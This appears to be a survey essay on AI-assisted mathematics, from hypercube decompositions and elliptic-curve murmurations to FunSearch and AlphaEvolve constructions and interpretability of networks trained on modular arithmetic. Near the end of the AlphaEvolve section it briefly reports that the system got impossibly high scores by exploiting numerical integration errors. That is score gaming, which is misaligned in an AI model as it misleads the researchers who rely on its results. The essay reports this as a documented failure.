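Hypercube decompositions soon became a research topic in their own right. Gaetz and Grant Barkley began working on the conjecture in 2022, and the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute interview describes the excitement the new approach had caused. *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals* (2023) introduced a stricter kind of hypercube decomposition and used it to prove invariance for a special class of intervals. *A note on Combinatorial Invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials* (2024) reduced the problem for symmetric groups to a conjecture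 about graphs that does not involve the polynomials.

Barkley and Gaetz (2024) proved the hypercube conjecture itself for intervals that start at the identity, the first proof for any non-trivial class. Other mathematicians had already proved invariance for these intervals in 2006, so the new result mattered mainly as evidence that the formula is right. By Thurston's measure this is a good record, since other people took up the idea, changed it and used it to prove things. But it took three years to prove the conjecture even for intervals where invariance was already known.

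The next advance on invariance was *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Barkley, Gaetz and Lam, 2026), which proved that the unlabelled interval determines one coefficient, that of q. According to the interview, they extended ideas of Dyer and Leonardo Patimo after discussions in Sydney about recent work on pieces of Schubert varieties. The machine-learning project had drawn Barkley and Gaetz to the problem, but the interview does not describe hypercubes as part of the proof. In May, *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) still called the hypercube approach very promising for the full problem.

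In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the full conjecture by its unreleased model, listed as number 168 in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Specialists have been cautious about the proof. Caselli and Marietti (2026) had already drafted *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group*, which was motivated mainly by the conjecture. They added a remark that their method was of interest whatever the proof's "eventual status". A month later, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026), in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, wrote only that the manuscript "claims to prove" the conjecture. Both papers mention the proof in their introductions but don't describe how it works. *PatternMiner* (2026), a paper on a system in which a language model trains and interprets small networks, still treats intervals with a length difference of thirteen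 as an open case.

AI has produced a proof, but these specialists have neither endorsed it nor explained its idea. Even if they accept it, the hypercube conjecture would remain unproved. Invariance says that the unlabelled graph determines the polynomial, whereas the hypercube conjecture gives a specific way to compute it. In *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities*, Libedinsky (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting a recently announced proof in full generality but describing the problem of defining the polynomials directly from the unlabelled interval as "wide open". Esposito and colleagues are pursuing a stronger statement that the OpenAI proof does not settle. They group the paths through an interval into families, in which any path can be turned into any other by changing one intermediate point at a time, and try to recover information about the polynomial from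 each family.

Libedinsky's own theorem replaces the interval with a polytope, a solid with flat faces in any number of dimensions. For a certain class of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, polytopes of the same shape and size have the same polynomial, and one can construct the polynomial from the polytope alone. In one example, two five-dimensional polytopes, each with 68 vertices, have the same shape and size, although they come from symmetry groups with 1,920 and 51,840 elements.

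Libedinsky had conjectured the theorem, worked out what makes two polytopes match and expected the proof to take a particular route. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, given little more than the statement, produced a three-page argument along essentially the same route. Libedinsky then corrected its errors and expanded it to more than twenty pages. This is a small piece of evidence that people and machines share concepts, but it is weakened because the model had learned from human mathematics. Two of the four reasons for a match had also appeared in Libedinsky's earlier work.

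### Waves in the averages of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ − x. Number theorists study it by counting solutions modulo a prime p, which means keeping only remainders after division by p. They add one point "at infinity" and record how far the count falls short of p + 1:

a_p = p + 1 − (number of points modulo p)

For y² = x³ − x and p = 5 there are seven solutions, so eight points in all, and a₅ = 6 − 8 = −2. A curve's rank is the number of independent infinite families of solutions in fractions it has, so a curve of rank 0 has only finitely many such solutions. A curve's conductor is a whole number, built from the primes at which the curve degenerates, that roughly measures its complexity.

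Computing the rank can be very hard. *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026) traces the discovery to attempts to predict the rank by machine learning from a limited list of a_p values. The classifiers did surprisingly well. A classifier can succeed if a_p values differ systematically between curves of different rank, so Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov looked for such a difference. They took all the curves with conductor in a given range, such as 7,500 to 10,000, grouped them by rank, and averaged a_p over each group for each prime.

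For small primes the average was positive for rank 0 and negative for rank 1. Number theorists would roughly expect this, since a curve with many solutions in fractions tends to have many solutions modulo p as well. But at larger primes the two averages changed places, and later they changed back, so the plot showed two waves that were nearly mirror images. The values for a single curve vary too irregularly for this pattern to be visible. The waves reminded the discoverers of flocks of starlings, so they called them murmurations.

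Once the researchers asked why the predictions worked, they could find the patterns in elliptic curves by averaging, without examining how a classifier worked internally. Anyone with a large table of elliptic curves could have computed the same averages earlier.

Further computations, mostly by Andrew Sutherland, made the pattern more precise. Alex Cowan's *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) describes the pattern's characteristic feature, which is that it stays the same if the primes and the conductors are scaled together. If the conductors double, the same waves appear at primes twice as large, so the natural variable is the prime divided by the conductor. The direction of the wave should also depend only on whether the rank is even or odd. Theorists therefore usually work with the root number ε, which is either 1 or −1. According to the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, it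 is 1 exactly when the rank is even. They multiply each a_p by ε, which flips one of the mirror-image waves, and average all the results together.

### The explanation for modular forms

Modular forms are highly symmetric functions, each with a weight, a level N and coefficients a_p. By the modularity theorem, every elliptic curve with conductor N has the same a_p as some modular form of weight 2 and level N. Sutherland's computations had suggested that modular forms also show murmurations. Martin (2025) reports in *Variations on murmurations* that Nina Zubrilina then proved this for squarefree levels, which are those not divisible by the square of any prime.

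The proof uses a trace formula, an identity that turns a sum over all modular forms of a given level into something one can calculate. For weight 2, the sum of εa_p becomes mainly a sum of class numbers, which count the essentially different quadratic expressions of a given discriminant. There is one class number for each whole number r that makes 4pN − r²N² positive. If y = p/N, this quantity equals N²(4y − r²). The class number for a large D is on average proportional to √D, so each r contributes a multiple of N√(4y − r²). The number of forms to average over is also roughly proportional to N, so N cancels and only y is left. The pattern therefore stays the same when p and N grow in proportion.

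It also explains the curve's shape. Each time y passes a value of r²/4 (1/4, 1, 9/4 and so on), a new square-root term pushes the curve up, while another term, proportional to y, pulls it steadily down. The two effects nearly cancel over long stretches, leaving the wave. A number theorist can follow this outline in a few minutes. The method also works in other cases, and Cowan lists further proofs by trace formulas for Dirichlet characters, which are among the simplest objects of this kind, and for modular forms of level 1 as the weight varies.

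The argument doesn't explain the pattern in elliptic curves, where it was first found. Elliptic curves correspond only to the small minority of modular forms whose coefficients are rational numbers, and the trace formula adds up all the forms of a given level without separating these from the rest. In Cowan's words, the elliptic curve case "remains mysterious", without even a heuristic prediction for the original experiments.

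Some later papers study an easier question by ordering elliptic curves by height, the size of the coefficients in the equation, instead of by conductor. One can list all curves up to a given height by letting the coefficients run through a range, which makes averages modulo p much easier to control. According to *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025), Cowan established a form of murmurations for elliptic curves, but only by assuming the ratios conjectures, which are unproved predictions about averages of the functions that encode the a_p. In November 2026, *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* still reported that no one had proved an explicit formula for the waves of elliptic curves.

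### Why some explanations came sooner

Mathematicians explained the parts for which they already had the right tool. Zubrilina's proof came only about eighteen months after the discovery, because the trace formula computes the kind of average in which the waves appear. The discovery paper appeared in a journal only later, in 2025, according to the references in *Universal murmuration and Hecke augmentation* (2026). The team announced the labelled hypercube formula with a proof in 2021, which they could do because keeping 0 in place has a meaning in the geometry of Schubert varieties.

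Mathematicians had no such tool for the remaining statements. Blundell and colleagues could only show that their conjecture for general hypercube decompositions would follow from a technical property of certain cohomology groups, which they did not prove. Five years later, the conjecture is still not known to hold for all intervals. A formula for elliptic curves also has not been proved, four years after the first plots.

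In both cases, people could state the pattern long before they could prove it. The patterns involved cubes inside a graph and averages over a family of curves, which are ordinary mathematical ideas that specialists did not find hard to grasp. This fits convergent realism, but both cases were subject to a selection effect, because a regularity that a network used but nobody could state would not have led to a conjecture. The network contributed more in the work on permutations, where it drew attention to edges that the mathematicians had no prior reason to single out. The classifiers for elliptic curves mainly gave people a reason to look at their data again.

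## Do programs and constructions found by search explain themselves?

Search systems, unlike the networks trained on knots, permutations and elliptic curves, produce a finished object, such as a set of points or a program that builds one. People can usually check that the object is correct but may still not know why it works.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system built at Google DeepMind that searches for short programs instead of lists of coordinates. The main test was a problem about cap sets.

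### Cap sets and FunSearch

Take all lists of n digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2, and add lists digit by digit, keeping only remainders after division by 3. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three different ones add up to zero. Geometrically, the lists are points in a grid, and no three chosen points lie on a line, where a line may leave the grid on one side and re-enter on the other. In dimension two the largest cap sets have four points, for example these:

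```
X X .
X X .
. . .
```

Adding a point in any empty place would complete a line. The bottom right place, for instance, is on the diagonal through the top left and the centre. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension six, where it is 112. Dimension eight has 6,561 points, and far too many collections of them to check them all.

In FunSearch, a language model writes code rather than listing the points of a cap set itself. The researchers wrote a fixed program that builds the set greedily, going through the points in order of priority and keeping each one that does not complete a line with two already kept. Only the function that assigns the priorities changes, and it starts by treating all points alike. The language model receives two of the better functions found so far and writes a new one. The fixed program runs it, and the size of the resulting cap set is its score.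 The system stores working functions in a database and draws the next two from it, favouring high scores and short code.

The database holds several separate populations. Every four hours the system deletes the worse half of them and restarts each from a good function in one of the surviving populations, so that the search does not get stuck on a single idea. The language model does not learn during the search, and it wrote about a million functions in total. In dimension eight, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, where the previous record was 496. Only four of 140 runs found a cap set of that size.

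### What people learned from reading the code

The winning function's priorities depend on whether a point has the same digit in mirrored positions, one counted from the front and the other from the back. The researchers noticed this, simplified the code by hand and derived an explicit construction that uses such reflections. The construction resembles the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in dimension six, with 112 points. They write that inspecting the code gave them "a degree of understanding" of the set.

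*What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) classes FunSearch as a generator of objects, not of proofs. The set has no lines because the greedy procedure rejects any point that would complete one, but it would do this for any priority function, so this doesn't explain the set's size. Whether a function leads to 512 points or 480 depends on thousands of rejections that nobody can foresee from the code, so one has to run it. Someone who understood why a function leads to a set of a given size could predict that size without running the code, or say what to expect in dimension nine.

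Reading the code was more useful for a related question, how fast cap sets grow with the dimension. Joining every list in one cap set to every list in another gives a cap set in the combined dimension. Mathematicians therefore measure growth by the capacity, which is the value that the n-th root of the largest size in dimension n approaches as n grows. The four points in dimension two show that the capacity is at least √4 = 2, and the Hill cap raises this to about 2.196. The 512 points give only about 2.181, so this record does not improve the bound. The best lower bounds come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into huge ones, and before FunSearch they had reached 2.2180.

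FunSearch found an admissible set of lists of length 12 that raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that the code treated the twelve positions as four groups of three, and when they checked the set, they found that rotating the three positions within any group leaves it unchanged. The search had not been set up to look for this symmetry. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry. There are far fewer of these, so the search could handle much longer lists, and with length 24 it raised the bound to 2.2202, still far below the upper bound of 2.756. The researchers did not explain why good admissible sets should have the symmetry.

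In one practical problem, the code did show why it worked. The task is to fit items of different sizes, which arrive one at a time, into as few bins as possible. A standard rule puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. Several of FunSearch's programs do this only when the fit is very tight and otherwise pick a roomier bin, which avoids small gaps that no later item is likely to fill. In simulations with 5,000 items, the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins fell from 3.98% to 0.68%.

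### AlphaEvolve and the Kakeya problem

DeepMind's next system of this kind, AlphaEvolve (2025), evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines of code, while FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and a fourth colleague tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases, improved on several and fell short in others.

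The system was used in two modes. In search mode, the evolving programs are search procedures, and each gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One call to the language model can then lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. But the final object often comes from a chain of different procedures, and reading them reveals little about it. In generalizer mode, a program has to solve the problem for every size, and its score is an average over many sizes. A stored list of coordinates could not do this, so the program has to contain some pattern.

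Generalizer mode worked well on the Kakeya problem over finite fields. Coordinates are remainders modulo a prime p, and one wants a small set of points that contains a whole line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found several new sets in three dimensions. Google's reasoning system Deep Think then derived proofs and formulas for their sizes, and another system, AlphaProof, turned one of the proofs into a formal proof in Lean. One of the sets works for all primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 and has

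p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid.

It is possible to see why this set contains the lines. Most of it consists of the points (x, y, z) for which y + x² + g + z and y + x² + g − z are both squares modulo p, where g = (p − 1)/4. Now take a line in direction (1, a, b). Along it x = t, while y is at plus a constant and z is bt plus another constant. The two expressions become

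t² + (a + b)t + constant  and  t² + (a − b)t + constant.

We can choose the line's starting point to give these expressions any constant terms we like. Completing the square gives the constants that turn them into (t + (a + b)/2)² and (t + (a − b)/2)². Both are then squares for every t, so the whole line lies in the set. Two smaller pieces cover the directions in which x does not change.

This argument works for any value of g. The choice of g only affects how much the pieces overlap. With g = 0, the set for p = 5 would have 55 points instead of 53. So a reader can follow why the formula gives a Kakeya set, but needs a separate count to see why AlphaEvolve's g is a good choice.

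In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which explained why the set's size deviates from a simple polynomial by an amount of order p^(3/2). AlphaProof could not formalize this proof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. They also noticed that, after a change of variables, the new set matched a published one exactly except inside a three-dimensional slice. They had not given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, so it seems to have reached the same idea independently, though the paper may have been in its language model's training data.

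People had a larger part in the work on Nikodym sets. In such a set, every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional construction used surfaces with complicated, high-degree equations, and Deep Think had trouble analysing it. The mathematicians switched to simpler surfaces, added some probability and obtained a smaller set than any known before, which Tao wrote about in a separate paper. They replaced the machine's construction more than they explained it, but it had suggested a useful approach. A hint from the researchers also helped AlphaEvolve. In the plane, over number systems with q elements where q is the square of a prime, it at first left out only about q log q of the q² points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without saying how, and it soon found such sets.

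### Spheres in eleven and twelve dimensions

The kissing number of a dimension is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. It is 6 for coins in the plane and 12 for balls in ordinary space. In dimension eleven, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593. It scored candidates by the total overlap between the spheres and produced a list of coordinates with no description of a pattern.

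Later searches found larger arrangements without explaining this one. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents post solutions to open problems and discuss them. One agent had almost removed the overlaps from an arrangement of 594 points when it noticed that most inner products between the points were close to whole numbers. Rounding made the arrangement exact. Analysis then showed that the arrangements with 594 to 600 points all shared the same 496 points, which led to a new arrangement with 604.

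The 604 points have a short description. Each point has eleven coordinates and lies at distance 2 from the origin. Two spheres do not overlap if the inner product of their points, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, is at most 2. Of the 496 shared points, 16 have one coordinate equal to 2 or −2 and zeros elsewhere. The other 480 have four coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. Those four coordinates occupy one of 30 sets of positions, and any two sets share at most two positions, so the inner product cannot exceed 2.

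The remaining 108 points use three perpendicular directions in the last three coordinates:

(2, 1, 2)/3,  (2, −2, −1)/3,  (1, 2, −2)/3.

In 96 of these points, two of the first eight coordinates are 1 or −1, and the last three form √2 times one of these directions or its opposite. The directions have to be tilted because some of the 480 points share two nonzero coordinates with such a point, one among the first eight and one among the last three. The first contributes at most 1 to the inner product and the second at most √2 × 2/3, or about 0.94, so the total stays below 2. If the directions ran along the axes, the second could contribute 1.41 and the spheres would overlap. Each of the last 12 points combines two of the tilted directions.

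Anyone who works through this knows why the arrangement is valid and what the tilt is for, but not whether 604 is the maximum. Georgiev and colleagues list an upper bound of 868 for dimension eleven.

In dimension twelve, the record of 840 points dated from 1971. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026), by Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun, reported an arrangement of 841, found by numerical optimization and released as a coordinate file. Three months later, Takhanov's *A quaternionic construction behind 841-point kissing arrangement in R^12* (2026) described the arrangement using quaternions, a four-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. If the twelve coordinates are read as three quaternions, 816 of the 841 points are slightly shifted copies of points in a neat 840-point arrangement. These 816 leave more room in the third quaternion than in the other two. The other 24 points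 of the neat arrangement lie in that third quaternion, and rearranging them makes room for one more. Takhanov calls the complexity of the coordinate file "largely superficial", although the paper does not address the finer structure of the small shifts.

More recent systems attempt to explain the constructions they find. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, report new records in nineteen dimensions from an AI system that also worked out the mathematics behind them. In dimension 25, for example, a layer of 552 points can move together without changing the distances between them, which makes room for one more point, the 197,580th. In November, *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) added records in thirteen dimensions. Its constructions start from a well-understood lattice in dimension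 48, with 52,416,000 points around the central sphere, and a computer search selects which parts of the lattice to reuse in the extra dimensions. One can follow why any such selection is allowed, but the one used is simply the best the search found.

### Forty-eight multiplications

The usual way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it twice to 4×4 matrices, first to 2×2 blocks and then within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The scheme is a list of 48 products, each multiplying a combination of entries from the first matrix by a combination from the second, with instructions for adding them up. Expanding all the brackets verifies the scheme but doesn't show why 48 products are enough.

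In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) identified a group of 32 transformations that map the scheme to itself and only reorder its products. The products form one family of 16 and one of 32, and the group generates each family from a single member, so two products and the group are enough to describe the whole scheme. They also found a change of coordinates that removes the complex numbers, so the scheme works for ordinary fractions too. They write that the structural origins of such symmetry groups "remain unclear", both for this scheme and for schemes that people found, including Strassen's.

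Others have since built on the scheme. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the number of additions, subtractions and scalings that accompany the 48 multiplications to 204. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) proves that any shorter scheme must differ from one version of this one in at least 13 of its 48 terms. Small changes to that version therefore cannot produce a scheme with 47 multiplications, although a quite different scheme might exist. All this work describes the scheme in detail, but none of it gives an argument that would have led anyone to expect 48.

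### Does searching for programs favour understandable answers?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues think programs found by search are easier to understand than lists of numbers. They argue that most problems people care about have structured solutions, and that a structured object is usually shorter to describe as a program than as a list. For example, the bound of 2.2202 comes from a partial admissible set of 237,984 lists, all generated by a few lines of code. Language models are also trained on code that people wrote, so they tend to write code that people can read. The symmetry in the admissible sets supports the researchers' view, because symmetric solutions are rare and FunSearch still found one. But FunSearch also selected for short code, and the researchers base their claim about understanding on their own experience with a few problems.

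AlphaEvolve's results are less favourable. One of the 67 problems was to slide n thin triangles, each pointing in a slightly different direction, over one another so that together they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve quickly beat a construction by Uri Keich for particular values of n, mostly with irregular arrangements. The researchers then asked for short, readable programs that work for any n. These did worse than Keich's construction for large n, and AlphaEvolve became competitive only after the researchers suggested Keich's method as a starting point.

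In another problem, the goal is to find a function whose overlap with shifted copies of itself comes close to being constant over an interval and zero elsewhere. AlphaEvolve's best answer was a step function with 50,000 steps, so irregular that Georgiev and colleagues found it difficult to plot. An agent on EinsteinArena has since improved the result with a function of 400,000 steps. Nobody seems to have found a pattern in either function, which makes them the clearest examples of opaque results in this group. But they are poor evidence for incommensurability, which requires a concept that people lack, because a long numerical optimization can produce a good function without using any concept.

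The arrangements of 604 and 841 spheres, by contrast, came from searches over coordinates, which gave people no readable program to study, yet both have short descriptions in familiar terms. Whether people can understand a construction seems to depend mainly on whether its structure is simple. A program makes that structure easier to notice, and generalizer mode steers the search toward it.

These examples probably make constructions look easier to understand than they are, because researchers report failures less often than successes. Georgiev and colleagues did list theirs, including an early attempt in which AlphaEvolve got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the numerical integration. But EinsteinArena stores a submission only if it improves on the same agent's previous best. Someone who studies a coordinate file for a month and finds no pattern has even less to publish. Reported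 failures also need careful reading. *GigaEvo* (2025), a paper on an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, reported that the system could reach 840 spheres in dimension twelve but no more. The arrangement with 841 appeared seven months later.

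## Can mathematics be read out of a trained network's weights?

The searches for cap sets and sphere arrangements produced finished objects that people could study, but training a network produces only weights. The mathematicians who worked on knots found their formula without working out what the weights computed. Other researchers train small networks on problems from arithmetic and algebra, then try to work out from the weights which method the training has produced.

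### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got these right but still failed on the rest, so it had apparently memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

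Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents numbers as angles. A clock face shows the idea with 12 in place of 113. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These angles add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60. The hour at 60 degrees is 2, which equals 8 + 6 modulo 12.

The network doesn't store the angle itself but the cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. On Nanda and colleagues' account, it combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

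cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 1 + 2 on the clock, the point for 1 is (0.87, 0.5) and the point for 2 is (0.5, 0.87). The first identity gives 0.87 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.87 = 0, and the second gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, which is 1 up to rounding error. The resulting point, (0, 1), lies at 90 degrees, the position of 3.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point. The correct answer, 3, scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and with 113 numbers on the circle the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. Using several circles together widens this gap. On a second clock, where each number advances by 150 degrees instead of 30, 2 and 4 are far from 3 and score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 3 a total of 2 and every other number at most 1. The network for 113 uses five circles,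 on which each number advances by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn.

The evidence for this reading begins with Fourier analysis, which breaks a list of values into regular waves. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six are noticeable in the network's table of number representations, and the later layers use five of those. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this sum, the loss fell to about a fifth of its former value. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss a lot, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. These tests are stronger than the saliency measurements on knots because the researchers changed what the network computes and checked whether the result changed as expected.

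Reading the weights also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the five frequencies contributed at each stage of training, and found that the circles formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. Performance improved suddenly afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers.

### The clock and the pizza

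In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks modulo 59 and described a second method. The method above, which they call the clock, requires multiplying coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. A transformer can do this with attention, which controls how strongly the network draws on each part of the input. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to be the same for all inputs, the network seemed to average the two points instead.

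Averaging works because all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. On the clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 2 and the midpoint between 0 and 3 both lie at 45 degrees. The numbers 5 and 10 also add up to 3 modulo 12, and their midpoint lies on the same line, on the other side of the centre. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza, which gave the method its name. The method fails for numbers opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre of the clock, although their sums are different.

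This weakness showed up in the outputs. The score for the correct answer depended on how far apart the two inputs were, which should not happen with the clock. For a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for 75%. A network cut down to one circle got 33% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

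It seemed that a small change in a network's design could lead to a quite different algorithm, so what people learned from one network might not apply to others.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that the clock and the pizza both carry out one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 is 10. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group. Their analysis implies that the number of circles a network needs grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

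In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, largely the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the pizza's disc of midpoints inside the supposed clock as well. They then compared hundreds of trained networks and could hardly tell the two designs apart. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

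If they are right, the account by Nanda and colleagues is wrong about how the network combines its two inputs. The network would reach the sum through midpoints, not by multiplying coordinates. The account's claims about the circles, the five frequencies and the final scores would still hold, because the tests of those parts did not depend on this step. A reading can therefore pass demanding tests and still be wrong about one of its steps.

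### Two readings of the same permutations

Five items can be reordered in 120 ways, called permutations, and applying one permutation after another gives another permutation. In February 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda analyzed networks that had learned to combine permutations in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each permutation so that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. Two families of matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in the network's outputs. Rotations of a circle can also be written as matrices, so the clock is a special case of this method.

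Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simple case of whether a permutation is even or odd. In their account, each neuron (a single unit of the network) tests where an item ends up.

Suppose a neuron tests whether two permutations of five items together move item 1 to place 5. The first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether it puts item 1 in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second moves the item in some place to place 5, and it contributes the opposite number for that place, so −4 for place 1, −2 for place 2 and so on. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the first permutation puts item 1 in the place that the second moves to place 5. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of item and place, are enough to identify the resulting permutation.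 A set such as "all permutations that move item 1 to place 5" is called a coset.

Neurons in these networks output zero when their total is negative, so a single neuron misses many of the cases where the answer is no. Stander and colleagues changed the networks so that negative totals counted as positive ones. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell. This makes sense if the neurons test for cosets, but nothing in the matrix account would lead us to expect it.

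A year later, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that each earlier explanation was partly right. The neurons do use the matrices, but only through the way the matrices swap a few special points with one another. For permutations of four items, these points can be the corners of a tetrahedron; for five items, they can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. This explains why the numbers in the neurons look like matrix entries and also stay constant on cosets. It also explains why networks in the first paper learned one family of 4×4 matrices much more often than another. The more common family needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100.

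Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter test. Someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations. They turned their explanation into a program that computes such a guarantee. For 45 of their 100 networks, it proved an accuracy of at least 95% in about a third of the time a full check takes. When they tried the same with the coset account, they got no guarantee, although they note that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, and got similar results. Such interventions are better for refuting an explanation than for confirming one.

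They claim to understand only about half of their networks. In many of the others they could see what had gone wrong, such as missing neurons, and what remains unexplained in these looks more like imperfect training than unfamiliar mathematics. McCracken and colleagues have since argued that the coset findings fit their own scheme for addition, but for groups in general they offer this as a conjecture to test. Researchers still use the task. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) follows the setup of Stander and colleagues and tries to compute where training will end up before it begins.

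### Greatest common divisors

Looking at the weights isn't always necessary. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers, and worked out what they did from inputs and outputs alone. Each transformer gives the same answer for nearly all pairs with the same greatest common divisor. The divisors it gets right form a list, which at first consists of products of the primes that divide the base in which the numbers are written. If a pair's greatest common divisor is not on the list, the transformer gives the largest number on the list that divides both inputs.

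In base 10 the list begins with numbers such as 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10, because a number's last digits show whether these divide it. Given 12 and 18, the network answers 2 instead of 6, since neither 3 nor 6 is on its list. With longer training and a better choice of examples, small primes such as 3 join the list, and the best networks handled 91 of the possible answers up to 100. The mistakes show that the networks had not discovered Euclid's algorithm, the standard method since antiquity, although someone who saw only the correct answers might think they had.

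### Recognition and discovery

In all these cases people already knew the mathematics. They could compute every correct answer themselves, and they could compare the weights with trigonometry, cosets and matrices. Chughtai and colleagues said they knew of no earlier description of their algorithm, but it combines textbook facts, and it is now doubtful that the networks use it in that form. These successes show that people can recognize known ideas in a network's weights.

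Even so, the networks learned human concepts such as circles and cosets without being given them, which is some evidence for convergent realism. This also happens in models trained on a much wider range of material. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. But the methods used to study networks favour finding human concepts. As Pierucci and colleagues point out, most interpretability research begins with a concept that people have specified. A probe, for instance, is a small model trained to detect some property in a network's internal numbers. It needs examples that someone has already labelled with that property, so it cannot find a concept for which nobody has a label.

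The clearest attempt to learn something new is *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Huang, Jackson and Lee, 2026). A Dyck path is a mountain outline made of equal numbers of up and down steps that never goes below its starting height. The zeta map turns each path into another one, and mathematicians already had several ways to compute it. The researchers trained a very small transformer on the 742,900 paths with 13 up steps and looked at which parts of the input it used while writing its answer. It began at the highest peaks and moved down the slopes to their right, ignoring the up steps. Blocking its access to them hardly affected its accuracy.

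This suggested a procedure in which walkers start from the peaks and descend on both sides, and the output records the steps they meet, one height at a time. Take this path:

```
 /\/\
/    \
```

Two steps end at height 2, both of them up. Read from right to left, the steps that end at height 1 are down, down and up. The last step ends at height 0 and goes down. Written one after another, they give a new path:

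```
 /\
/  \/\
```

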